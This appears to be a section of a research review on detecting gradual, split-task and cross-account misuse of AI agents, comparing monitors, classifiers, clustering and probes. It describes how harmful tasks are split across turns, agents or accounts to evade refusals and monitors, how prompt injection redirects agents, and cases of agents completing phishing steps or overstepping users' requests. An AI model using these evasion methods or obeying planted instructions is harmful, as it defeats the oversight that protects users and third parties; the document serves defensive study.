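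The overlap probably depends on the form the gradual misuse takes. Escalation often ends in an answer that is harmful by itself, which an output monitor could catch even after a long conversation has made the joint monitor less accurate. If every answer in a task looks harmless, an output monitor that reads them one at a time will rarely add anything. In that case, the operator would do better to keep the joint monitor at its original threshold and use the extra computation to give it more of the history in a usable form.

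## Which signal works when the model acts through tools?

An agent can send an email, run code or move money, so its output includes actions as well as text. In the job fraud, people submitted the documents ChatGPT wrote, but an agent with a browser could submit the applications itself. A monitor that checks each tool call (the agent's instruction to outside software) before it runs could stop the submission even after the agent has written the documents.

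Tools also bring in text that neither the user nor the model wrote. An attacker can plant an instruction, such as an order to forward private files, in a web page or document that the agent will read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user is usually the victim and has made an honest request, so an input monitor that reads only the user's messages would miss the attack.

Agents' own refusals offer little protection against harmful tasks that are split into parts. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks involving databases, file storage and messaging. Six of the agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when they received each one whole. When the tasks arrived in parts, those six refused at some point in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks and fully completed 42.7% to 68.3%. Most of the failures were mistakes in using the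 tools. The researchers cleared the conversation between parts, so the agents had no history from which to recognise the whole task. But each part changed files and records that the next part used, so a monitor that logged the agent's actions would have had evidence that the agent lacked.

### A benchmark for both threats

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests monitors on both split tasks and prompt injection, using about 6,200 transcripts of a user, an agent and the agent's tools. The split tasks come from DecomposedHarm, which supplies only the user's requests, so Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's messages and made up the tools' results. This produced 1,164 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. For prompt injection, the researchers took recorded runs from an existing test, cut them off around the point where the agent reads the planted instruction,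 and had Gemma write the rest. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 of these transcripts and ignores it in the other 947, which count as harmless. The remaining 1,644 transcripts test refusals.

The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations, most of them general-purpose models with written instructions. Five designs illustrate the main differences:

| Monitor | What it reads | What it judges |
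|---|---|---|
| Content monitor | The user's messages and the tools' results | Whether the tasks are malicious |
| Intent monitor | The whole conversation so far | Whether the tasks together are malicious |
| Action monitor | The whole conversation so far | Whether the agent's current action is malicious |
| Single-message monitor | The agent's current message | Whether the action in it is harmful |
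| Two-step monitor | Quotations that a separate model call picks from the conversation | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is |

Pramod and colleagues call the content and intent monitors "content-framed" and the other three "action-framed". The intent and action monitors receive the same text but score it on different questions. They also run at different points, because the intent monitor scores every message and the action monitor scores only the agent's.

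### The harm window

The harm window starts at the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and ends at the tool call that carries out the final goal. An agent may do several harmful things before it reaches its goal, whereas the closure turn marks the single point at which a user has enough to do harm.

The paper's example has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The user leads the agent through a phishing scheme to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords, and mixes in unrelated requests.

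| Message | What happens | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The agent drafts the phishing email | Early |
| 22 | The agent creates an email account | Early |
| 24 | The user asks the agent to send the email to employees | Early |
| 25 | The agent agrees and starts looking for addresses | In the window, which opens here |
| 32 | The agent sends the emails | In the window |
| 41–44 | The agent collects the replies, which contain passwords | In the window |
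| 51 | The agent logs in to the company's portal as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | The agent says it will send financial data to the attacker | In the window |
| 68 | The agent sends the data | In the window, which closes here |
| 71 | The agent reports that it has finished | Late |

This window is 44 messages long, while the median for split tasks is 10. In the injection transcripts it is never longer than three, because the agent acts almost immediately after deciding to obey the planted instruction. Only the first flag counts. A monitor that flags message 14 and every message after it gets no credit for timing.

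The window starts at message 25 because the labelling rules treat an unsent draft as harmless. That rule works for an agent that carries out the whole scheme, but less well for the job fraud, since a person can copy a draft out of the conversation and use it elsewhere.

Claude Opus 5 chose where each window opened in the split tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same transcripts and chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, and the researchers left those out of the recall and timing results. The timing figures are therefore less certain than the AUCs, which do not depend on where the window opens.

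### The same text, a different question

The main results use Gemma 4 as the monitor. The recall and timing columns show each monitor's best results when it flags at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A monitor's best recall and best timing may come from different thresholds.

| Monitor | Split tasks: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
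| Content | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% | 0.511 | – | – |
| Intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
| Action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Single-message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Two-step | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

On split tasks, the intent and action monitors separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones about equally well. On injection, the intent monitor performs close to chance, and no threshold brings its false positive rate below 63%. Every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, even when the agent ignores it, so a monitor asked whether the conversation contains malicious tasks can reasonably answer yes every time. The action monitor has to decide whether the agent followed the instruction, and it did better than the intent monitor on injection with all nine models that ran both.

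This result depends on the benchmark's definition of harm, which favours monitors of actions. A security team looking for poisoned documents would count flagging a malicious instruction as a success even if the agent ignored it. The definition also counts a flag as timely only if it falls on the agent's messages, so the content monitor cannot get credit for timing in injection cases. That rule does not fully explain the monitor's failure. When the researchers widened the window to include the message that delivers the instruction, the few content-framed monitors with a usable threshold flagged about 16% to 25% of harmful transcripts, but the first flag fell inside the window in only about 5% to 8%. Most of their flags came before the instruction arrived.

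Guard models had a similar weakness. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard had AUCs of about 0.9 on split tasks, but 0.80 and 0.63 on injection. Their policies list categories of harmful content, none of which describes an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave.

The single-message monitor's AUC of 0.904 on split tasks is surprisingly high, given that Brown and colleagues got an AUC of 0.60 when they ran a guard model on single parts of split questions. The tests differ in many ways, but part of the gap may be because actions are harder to disguise than questions. For example, logging in with someone else's password looks wrong even without the messages that led to it.

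Gemma may also have made the harmful actions too obvious. The researchers told it the user's goal so that it would interpret vague requests correctly, and it sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked. To check whether this helped the monitors, they regenerated 50 harmful transcripts without revealing the goal. The intent monitor flagged 40 of them, down from 42. But in 34 of those 40, the first flag was on a user message, and the user messages were identical in both versions. The check therefore provides little evidence about the action monitor, which scores the text that Gemma wrote.

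The 10% limit on false positives is also generous for a real service. With a 2% limit, the intent, action and single-message monitors running on Gemma had no usable threshold in five of the six combinations of monitor and threat. Their scores run only from 1 to 10, and too many harmless transcripts received the highest scores.

### Most first flags come early

On split tasks, even the two-step monitor placed its first flag inside the window in only about half of cases. The best result with Qwen3.6 as the monitor was 53.8%. Nearly all the other first flags came too early.

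Those figures use the most favourable threshold for each monitor, chosen after seeing the results, but an operator has to choose one in advance. When the researchers set thresholds on a separate group of harmless transcripts, the action monitor's first flag was early in 74.0% of harmful cases, inside the window in 21.4% and late in 0.6%. It missed the other 4.0%. The two-step monitor's share inside the window fell to 37.8%, and the intent monitor's to 3.8%.

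Much of the gap between the intent and action monitors arises because the intent monitor often flags the user's request, one message before the agent agrees to it, as at message 24 in the phishing example. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best share inside the window rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the action monitor's 43.3%. A service would probably prefer the flag at message 24, because it arrives before the agent has agreed to send the emails, but the benchmark gives it no credit.

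Pramod and colleagues examined 21 other flags that came well before the window, more than one message early. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or building a profile of a private person. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was a mistake.

### Error or warning?

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) also gives no credit for early flags, and the reason is stronger in this benchmark. In its rogue runs, a coding agent begins an authorised task and then does something unauthorised, such as copying secrets to an outside server. The agent does only authorised work before that step, so there is nothing to detect earlier. One monitor, which used 847 text patterns linked to security problems, flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs but also 77.8% of the clean ones. Only 23% of its flags on rogue runs came at the first rogue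 step or within three steps after it, about what random timing would achieve. A language model monitor flagged 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones, and 89% of its flags on rogue runs came within the same window.

In a split task, the user may have a harmful goal from the first message, so the early steps can contain real evidence of it. The flag at message 14 of the phishing example is correct about the user, and a block there would have prevented every harm that followed. The flag counts as an error only under a rule that the agent must first commit to something harmful.

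An early flag is useful if honest users rarely start the same way. A company's security team might ask an agent to draft a fake phishing email for staff training, then create an account to send it from. Felicia and colleagues pair each rogue run with a clean run of the same task, which shows how often a monitor flags the honest version. The harmless split tasks in the other benchmark are ordinary multi-step jobs, and their opening research step often matches that of a harmful task. But that benchmark's false positive rate is an average over all these jobs, so it doesn't show how often an early block would stop people like the security team.

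With an agent, the service can also respond to weak evidence without ending the session. After a flag at message 14, it could let the drafting continue but hold any outgoing email until a person or a more accurate monitor had checked it. This would delay the security team slightly and stop the attacker before message 32. It would not stop a user who copies the draft and sends it themselves.

### When the agent refuses

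The refusal test starts from 548 of the harmful split tasks. In one version, the agent refuses at the point where it would first have committed to a harmful action, so it never does anything the benchmark counts as harm. With Gemma as the monitor and thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts, the action monitor still flagged 46.9% of these refusals, the single-message monitor 28.1% and the intent monitor 95.1%.

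The intent monitor scored the refusal message itself at an average of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines a request because it looks like fraud, the refusal in effect contains the evidence that the request is malicious. The action monitor scored the refusals at 1.0, the minimum. All of its flags came from preparation earlier in the conversation, so for this monitor the test again mostly measures early flagging.

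Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent was about to refuse, and reviewing them takes time away from attacks that might succeed. That is reasonable for a monitor whose only job is to block actions. But a company that also investigates accounts might want the intent monitor to flag a user who tried to phish a firm's employees, even though the agent did nothing wrong, because the user could try again in a new conversation.

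### An action monitor in use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent in place of a human. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. It also removes the tools' results, which could contain planted instructions, and uses a separate probe to check those results before the agent reads them.

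Anthropic found that adding the agent's commentary and the tools' results made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested, so the user's messages were useful mainly for avoiding false alarms.

The monitor is a cascade. In a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, its fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reduced that to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, but that sample is too small to give a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

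Human approval may be a weak alternative to a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command to approve or reject. The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. In a separate test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded against the Claude models that ran with the monitor, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so that test provides little evidence of what the monitor added.

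Anthropic's monitor protects users from an agent that makes mistakes or obeys someone else, and it generally counts a user's instruction in an action's favour. In gradual misuse, that instruction can be evidence against the user. The user in the phishing example asked for the emails, the login and the data transfer, so a monitor that checked only for the user's consent would have approved all three. Anthropic's monitor also has rules against certain actions, such as sending internal data outside the company, which might have caught some of these steps.

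*ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard model that separately assesses, before each tool call, whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action is linked to a third party's attack, and whether the call itself is safe. A service could use the separate answers to warn a user whose agent had read a document containing malicious instructions, and to investigate a user who was directing the agent towards fraud.

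## What if the parts are spread over many conversations or accounts?

A joint monitor that starts fresh with each conversation cannot connect the parts. If the job fraudsters get a résumé in one conversation, a reference in a second and an excuse about the camera in a third, each exchange might have come from an honest applicant.

Brown and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind to measure how much less a monitor detects. A controlling model divided hacking exercises into narrow jobs, described them as ordinary engineering, and gave each to a separate GPT-5.2 agent without revealing the goal. The monitor read each agent's full context. At modest false positive rates, it caught nearly every attack that split the work within one conversation, but only about 20% of those that split it between agents. It typically caught the single-conversation attacks while they were still gaining access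 to the target, but the distributed attacks could complete almost the whole break-in.

Models also refuse less when the parts arrive separately. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, which experts had divided into parts. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained every part, 26% when the parts arrived one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new agent. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were not noticeably more vulnerable to separate parts.

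### The espionage campaign

The campaign against about thirty organisations, mentioned earlier, is the best-documented real case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Separate instances of Claude handled technical jobs such as scanning a system, checking whether a password worked or extracting data. The program that assigned these jobs also kept track of the attack and combined the results, so no instance of Claude needed the whole plan. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

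Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, after what it calls the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered an alert. Its investigators spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified affected organisations. They confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

The company does not explain which evidence connected one session to another, or how the attackers divided the work between accounts. It does report that at its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, and that far more data went into Claude than text came out. Investigators used these traffic patterns to work out how much Claude had done without human help. A monitor could measure the same patterns without judging the meaning of any request, but legitimate automated services can also be fast and process a lot of data.

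After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began building prototypes of systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### A buffer for each user

One remedy is to judge everything an account has sent, across all its conversations. Brown and colleagues tested this in their 2025 benchmark. They first considered a monitor that reads up to about 30 of a user's latest prompts. Ordinary use can push an important prompt out of that window, and a user can also push it out deliberately by sending harmless prompts.

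An alternative is a buffer that keeps the most suspicious prompts instead of the latest. A version of Llama Guard, trained on examples of the attack, scores each prompt as it arrives, and the service stores each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts. With each new prompt, a model reads the stored ones from most to least suspicious and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the service denies the user's later requests. This adds one model call per prompt, and the stored text can stay in a cache because it changes less often than a list of recent prompts.

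When the trained Llama Guard also made the final judgement, its AUC rose only from 0.76 on single prompts to 0.79 when it read the buffer. Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. This fits the earlier evidence that general models are good at finding the purpose behind a list of requests.

The researchers then mixed in more harmless prompts. The table gives the share of flags that were correct when each monitor caught 90% of harmful cases.

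| Harmful prompts | Judging single prompts | Judging the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The comparison misleadingly makes the buffer appear to resist dilution, because the middle column is based on prompts and the last on users. Harmful prompts become rarer down the table, so flags on single prompts are bound to become less accurate, while the proportion of harmful users need not change.

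The simulated users sent at most 400 prompts each. If the table used the same histories, fewer than one in ten harmful users in the bottom row would have sent a single harmful prompt. To catch 90% of those users, a monitor would have to flag nearly everyone. The steady figures in the last column may therefore reflect little more than the proportion of harmful users in the sample. Brown and colleagues say that harmless queries could still significantly raise false positives for every classifier they considered.

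The buffer also depends on the harmful parts looking somewhat more suspicious than the user's other prompts. A request to tailor a résumé might never score high enough to enter the buffer.

### Clustering requests from different accounts

To catch misuse that is spread over accounts, as in the job fraud, the monitor in the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues searches for related requests from any account while the service is running. It handles each new request in five steps:

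1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request with its context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** A second model converts the context into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. **Assign.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests and chooses the closest. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
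4. **Add up suspicion.** The cluster keeps its most suspicious requests, without duplicates, and the system adds together the highest scores.
5. **Judge.** A language model reads the request alongside related cases and allows or refuses it. This step runs only if the request itself looks suspicious, or if the cluster's total passes a threshold and enough of its requests are individually suspicious.

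Suppose the system adds up the five highest scores in each cluster and calls the language model when the total exceeds 2.5. Five accounts send related requests that each score 0.55. A standard monitor that acts only on scores above 0.9 would let all five through, but their total of 2.75 triggers a review.

Using cluster centres makes the search fast enough for live traffic. With a million stored transcripts in 5,000 clusters, the system would make 5,000 comparisons for each new request instead of a million. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of a standard monitor. The rest took longer, mainly because they had to wait for the language model's judgement.

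The researchers hid distributed attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations from records of coding agents and web assistants. They compared the new monitor with a standard one that used the same language model.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
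| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, looser threshold | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times, looser threshold | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The standard monitor does better here than you would expect from the earlier 20%, probably in part because a campaign counts as caught after one refusal.

At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. If 100 conversations in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct even if the monitor caught all 100. That is too many errors for automatic refusal on a large service, but the clusters could help to choose cases for a more accurate check. The monitor was following a deliberately strict policy that could block legitimate security work, so a more permissive policy might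 produce fewer false flags.

Clustering also caught campaigns earlier. Brown and colleagues count the attacker's turns before a harmful turn is first refused. In the slowest cases, this count fell from 37.2 with a standard monitor to 25.4 with clustering. Some of this drop comes from missing fewer campaigns, because a missed campaign counts at its full length and the clustering monitor in this comparison caught 85.0% of campaigns, compared with 68.3% for the standard one.

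### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which gave them much more information than a real attacker would have.

They found that changes in vocabulary could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters and delay a review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. They therefore checked several related clusters for each request and removed duplicates from the stored evidence. The monitor caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) that tried to mislead the judging model with false information.

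The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to do. People looking for a working jailbreak reused variants of the same prompt, even after switching user identities, and the variants fell into the same clusters.

For both jailbreaks and distributed attacks, the monitor flagged more requests as related evidence built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose as the text grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, then stopped increasing. The monitor's instructions may partly explain this difference, because they tell the judging model to treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. Testing the monitor without that instruction would show how much of the difference comes from the evidence itself.

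### Adding up different parts

Clustering groups similar text, so it works best when a campaign repeats the same kind of request and is poorly suited to a task made of dissimilar parts. Requests from many accounts for similar fake résumés would probably end up in one cluster. Requests for the résumé, the reference and the camera excuse for a single applicant might not, because their subjects differ. Shared details could still bring them together, since the embedding covers the whole context.

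Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a list of the parts each user has obtained. Experts first write down the components of each kind of attack. After a session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). If vⱼ is the list of marks for session j, the user's total inventory is:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

A component is present in the inventory V if it appeared in any session. For the job fraud, the components might be a résumé, a reference, interview answers and a camera excuse. A session that produced the résumé would give 1000 and one that produced the reference would give 0100, so V would be 1100. A second résumé would not change V. Magnet flags the user once V contains a chosen fraction of the components.

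The researchers compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 cases. The reported percentages match a split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, so readers can calculate the false positive rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% | 4.2% |
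| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 3.6% |

Connecting the sessions made a large difference, whichever method the detector used. Magnet caught five more attacks than the 20-message method and raised one fewer false flag, too small a difference to establish which is better. In another test, the researchers filled the history with copies of one session's messages. At 25 copies, recall had fallen from 59% to 43% for the 20-message method and from 73% to 66% for Magnet, but the results varied a lot between test sizes.

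Magnet's inventory can only grow, so honest users with long histories could trigger false alarms. In the paper's example, a phishing attack needs a login form, an email template and hosting instructions, and a web developer could easily ask for all three in a year. The researchers tested the effect of adding harmless sessions to attack histories. This measures whether an attacker can hide among harmless work, but not how often a busy developer would trigger an alarm. Letting old entries expire would help the developer, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait.

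Magnet can find only the attacks its experts have already broken into components. It also relies on each attacker using one account, so the job fraudsters could have divided the four components among four accounts and left each account's inventory incomplete.

### Reviewing stored conversations in groups

A provider can take more time to search its stored records for campaigns, because no user is waiting for a reply. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that Anthropic built for this and for studying how people use Claude. A model summarises each conversation, and the system groups the summaries by meaning. Another model then gives each group a title and description, and analysts browse the groups on a map or in a hierarchy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

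Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also found accounts that used an identical complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. A simple search for matching text would have missed some of these groups.

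The groups also showed that Anthropic's existing classifiers often wrongly flagged conversations about résumés and job applications, possibly because these conversations contain so much personal information. A provider trying to catch the job fraud could easily worsen this problem by having a monitor treat résumé requests as suspicious.

Clio relies on patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is unlikely to detect a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues treat the groups of conversations it produces as leads for investigators, and Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on them.

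The system announced in Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) is now called Anthropic Insights, according to a 2026 update to that page. Anthropic has since let three outside research groups use it to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. Their research concerns how people use Claude, but Anthropic's misuse investigators also analyse stored records in bulk. They summarised the activity of each of the 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, and Anthropic used the patterns to update its classifiers and extend its probes. Offline analysis can therefore improve live monitoring even when it comes too late to stop the original misuse.

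Investigators can also connect people whose methods differ. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. These suspects used their own tools and methods, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to the same operation.

### Which side links the parts?

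Requests are useful for finding accounts that share an operator, because prompts written by one person or program often share a template or topic, as in two of the Clio cases. Answers are more useful for recording what each account has obtained, and Isak and Dressman argue that answers are also harder to disguise than requests.

Their experiment does not test that argument, because they did not also run Magnet on requests. The 2025 buffer reads only prompts, and the 2026 clustering monitor embeds the whole context. These systems differ in too many other ways for their results to show whether prompts or outputs are more useful for linking conversations.

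A monitor that stored both inputs and outputs could also look for text moving between accounts. In Isak and Dressman's attacks, one agent's output sometimes became part of another agent's instructions. A fraudster might likewise get a résumé from one account and paste it into a second to prepare interview answers. A match between one account's output and another's input would link the two directly, and finding it requires both kinds of text. None of these monitors explicitly searches for such matches, and colleagues who share documents would also produce them.

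### Identity, retention and privacy

To link conversations, a provider has to keep something from each one:

| Method | What connects the conversations | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user buffer | The account | Up to 30 prompts per user |
| Online clustering | Similar content | Cluster centres and suspicious contexts from many users |
| Magnet | The account | The components each user has obtained |
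| Clio in safety investigations | Similar content | Stored conversations and their links to accounts |

Keeping less data protects privacy but can discard evidence. A résumé request may look too ordinary to keep until a request for a false reference arrives weeks later. Magnet could delete the text and keep only its inventory, but an investigator could not then check whether an entry was correct. Anthropic also has contracts with some customers under which it does not retain their data, and Clio excludes these customers even from safety investigations.

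Methods that depend on accounts can miss misuse that one person spreads over several of them. Brown and colleagues point out that switching accounts takes effort, may require new payment details and can itself look unusual. They suggest providers could make disposable accounts harder to create, perhaps through stronger checks on identity or payment. Isak and Dressman propose linking accounts through payment methods, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to change than a username. But families, offices and universities share some of these, so a link between two accounts does not prove that one person controls both.

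Identity checks also fail when an attacker takes over a legitimate customer's access. In the ShinyHunters case, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks. A per-user monitor would have added the attacker's requests to the customer's record, where the customer's ordinary work could have made them harder to detect. If the monitor had then blocked the account, the customer would have lost access too.

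Anthropic omits two of Clio's privacy protections when it uses the system for safety investigations, so that it can identify particular accounts. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description reveals private information. Anthropic says its employees can't access raw conversations through this research use. In safety investigations, only a small number of authorised staff can see the results, and they may read conversations flagged for breaking the company's rules.

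Even Clio's privacy protections may be weaker than they appear. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could make Clio's published summaries reveal private facts by adding specially written conversations to the data. The tests used a local copy of the system and made-up medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, sex and one symptom, the researchers recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and almost all of their confident answers were correct. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew.

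Anthropic reported that outside testers hired to audit the system could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who could both add conversations and read the published summaries. Safety investigations avoid this risk if the results stay private, but they depend more on controlling which staff have access. A system such as Urania, which offers formal privacy guarantees, might be safer for research but would probably be of little use for finding a specific account, since strong guarantees of this kind hide what any one person contributed.

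Because the clustering monitor links accounts, it can also wrongly refuse an honest user's request partly because of what strangers have asked. The provider might be unable to explain the refusal without revealing other people's conversations, which would make it hard for the user to challenge.

Even if a provider links every account, its records cover only the work done on its own models. Anthropic shared information about the espionage campaign with other companies only after its own investigators had found it.

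## What have deployed classifier systems shown about the tradeoffs?

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025, paired a classifier that read the user's prompt with another that read the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. People invited to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different forbidden questions.

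The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and added refusals on about 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues write that both effects made the system harder to deploy. They also found that attackers could disguise a request or an answer well enough to pass a classifier that read only inputs or only outputs.

Disguise also hurts the attacker by making the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such method and to 49% with another. A user who splits a task into ordinary questions avoids this loss because the model answers each one normally.

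### From two classifiers to a probe

The exchange classifier made such disguises harder but needed 50% more computation. Anthropic's next version was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first, about a third the size of the second, checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the cascade uses an average of about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so any large further saving had to come from reducing the first stage's computation.

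The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Newer models and better engineering accounted for much of the reduction, since the updated second stage alone used three times less. The cascade reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8.

In the production design, which Anthropic tested in December 2025, a probe replaces the small classifier. As the answering model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a raw score, which is higher when the text looks more harmful. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little work. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000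 times as many.

The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses whenever the final score is above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.2 and the system refuses. The classifier can therefore reverse the probe's result, but only with a strongly opposing score.

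Anthropic ran this system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, the second stage would review 55,000 of every million queries and flag 500, clearing about 99% of the cases it received. A probe acting alone at the same threshold would refuse all 55,000.

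### Teaching the probe to wait

Like the Streaming Content Monitor, the probe has to score every token, but each of its training examples has only one label for the whole exchange. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one goes on to give forbidden instructions, ordinary training would push the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm throughout the opening.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this. The first is smoothing. If zₜ is the raw score at token t, training uses the average over the latest 16 tokens:

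z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single odd word then has little effect on the score. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The second change concerns how much each position counts in training:

loss = Σ wₜ × lossₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

Here lossₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at position t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. The full formula divides each score by an adjustable temperature, which the researchers set to 1. The weights make positions with high scores count far more than positions with low ones.

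If an exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the probe classifies the first two as harmless and the third as harmful.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalize the probe for scoring the opening as harmless, while the new weights give almost no weight to the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the new weights roughly triple the penalty for a false alarm at the end. The larger penalty suits a live system, in which one flag stops the rest of the exchange. Either change alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and the two together worked best. Reading every layer also helped. With all of them, about 1.4% of attacks in a stored set of some 7,000 exchanges succeeded.

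When misuse is gradual, this training avoids raising scores on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange, which protects honest users who begin the same way. But it relies on some passage in the exchange deserving a high score. If an operator labelled a split task "harmful" and every passage in it was ordinary, the formula would mainly raise the score of whichever passage already scored highest. Unless the activations at that point reflected how the parts fit together, the probe would probably learn to flag ordinary text.

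### What the four systems cost

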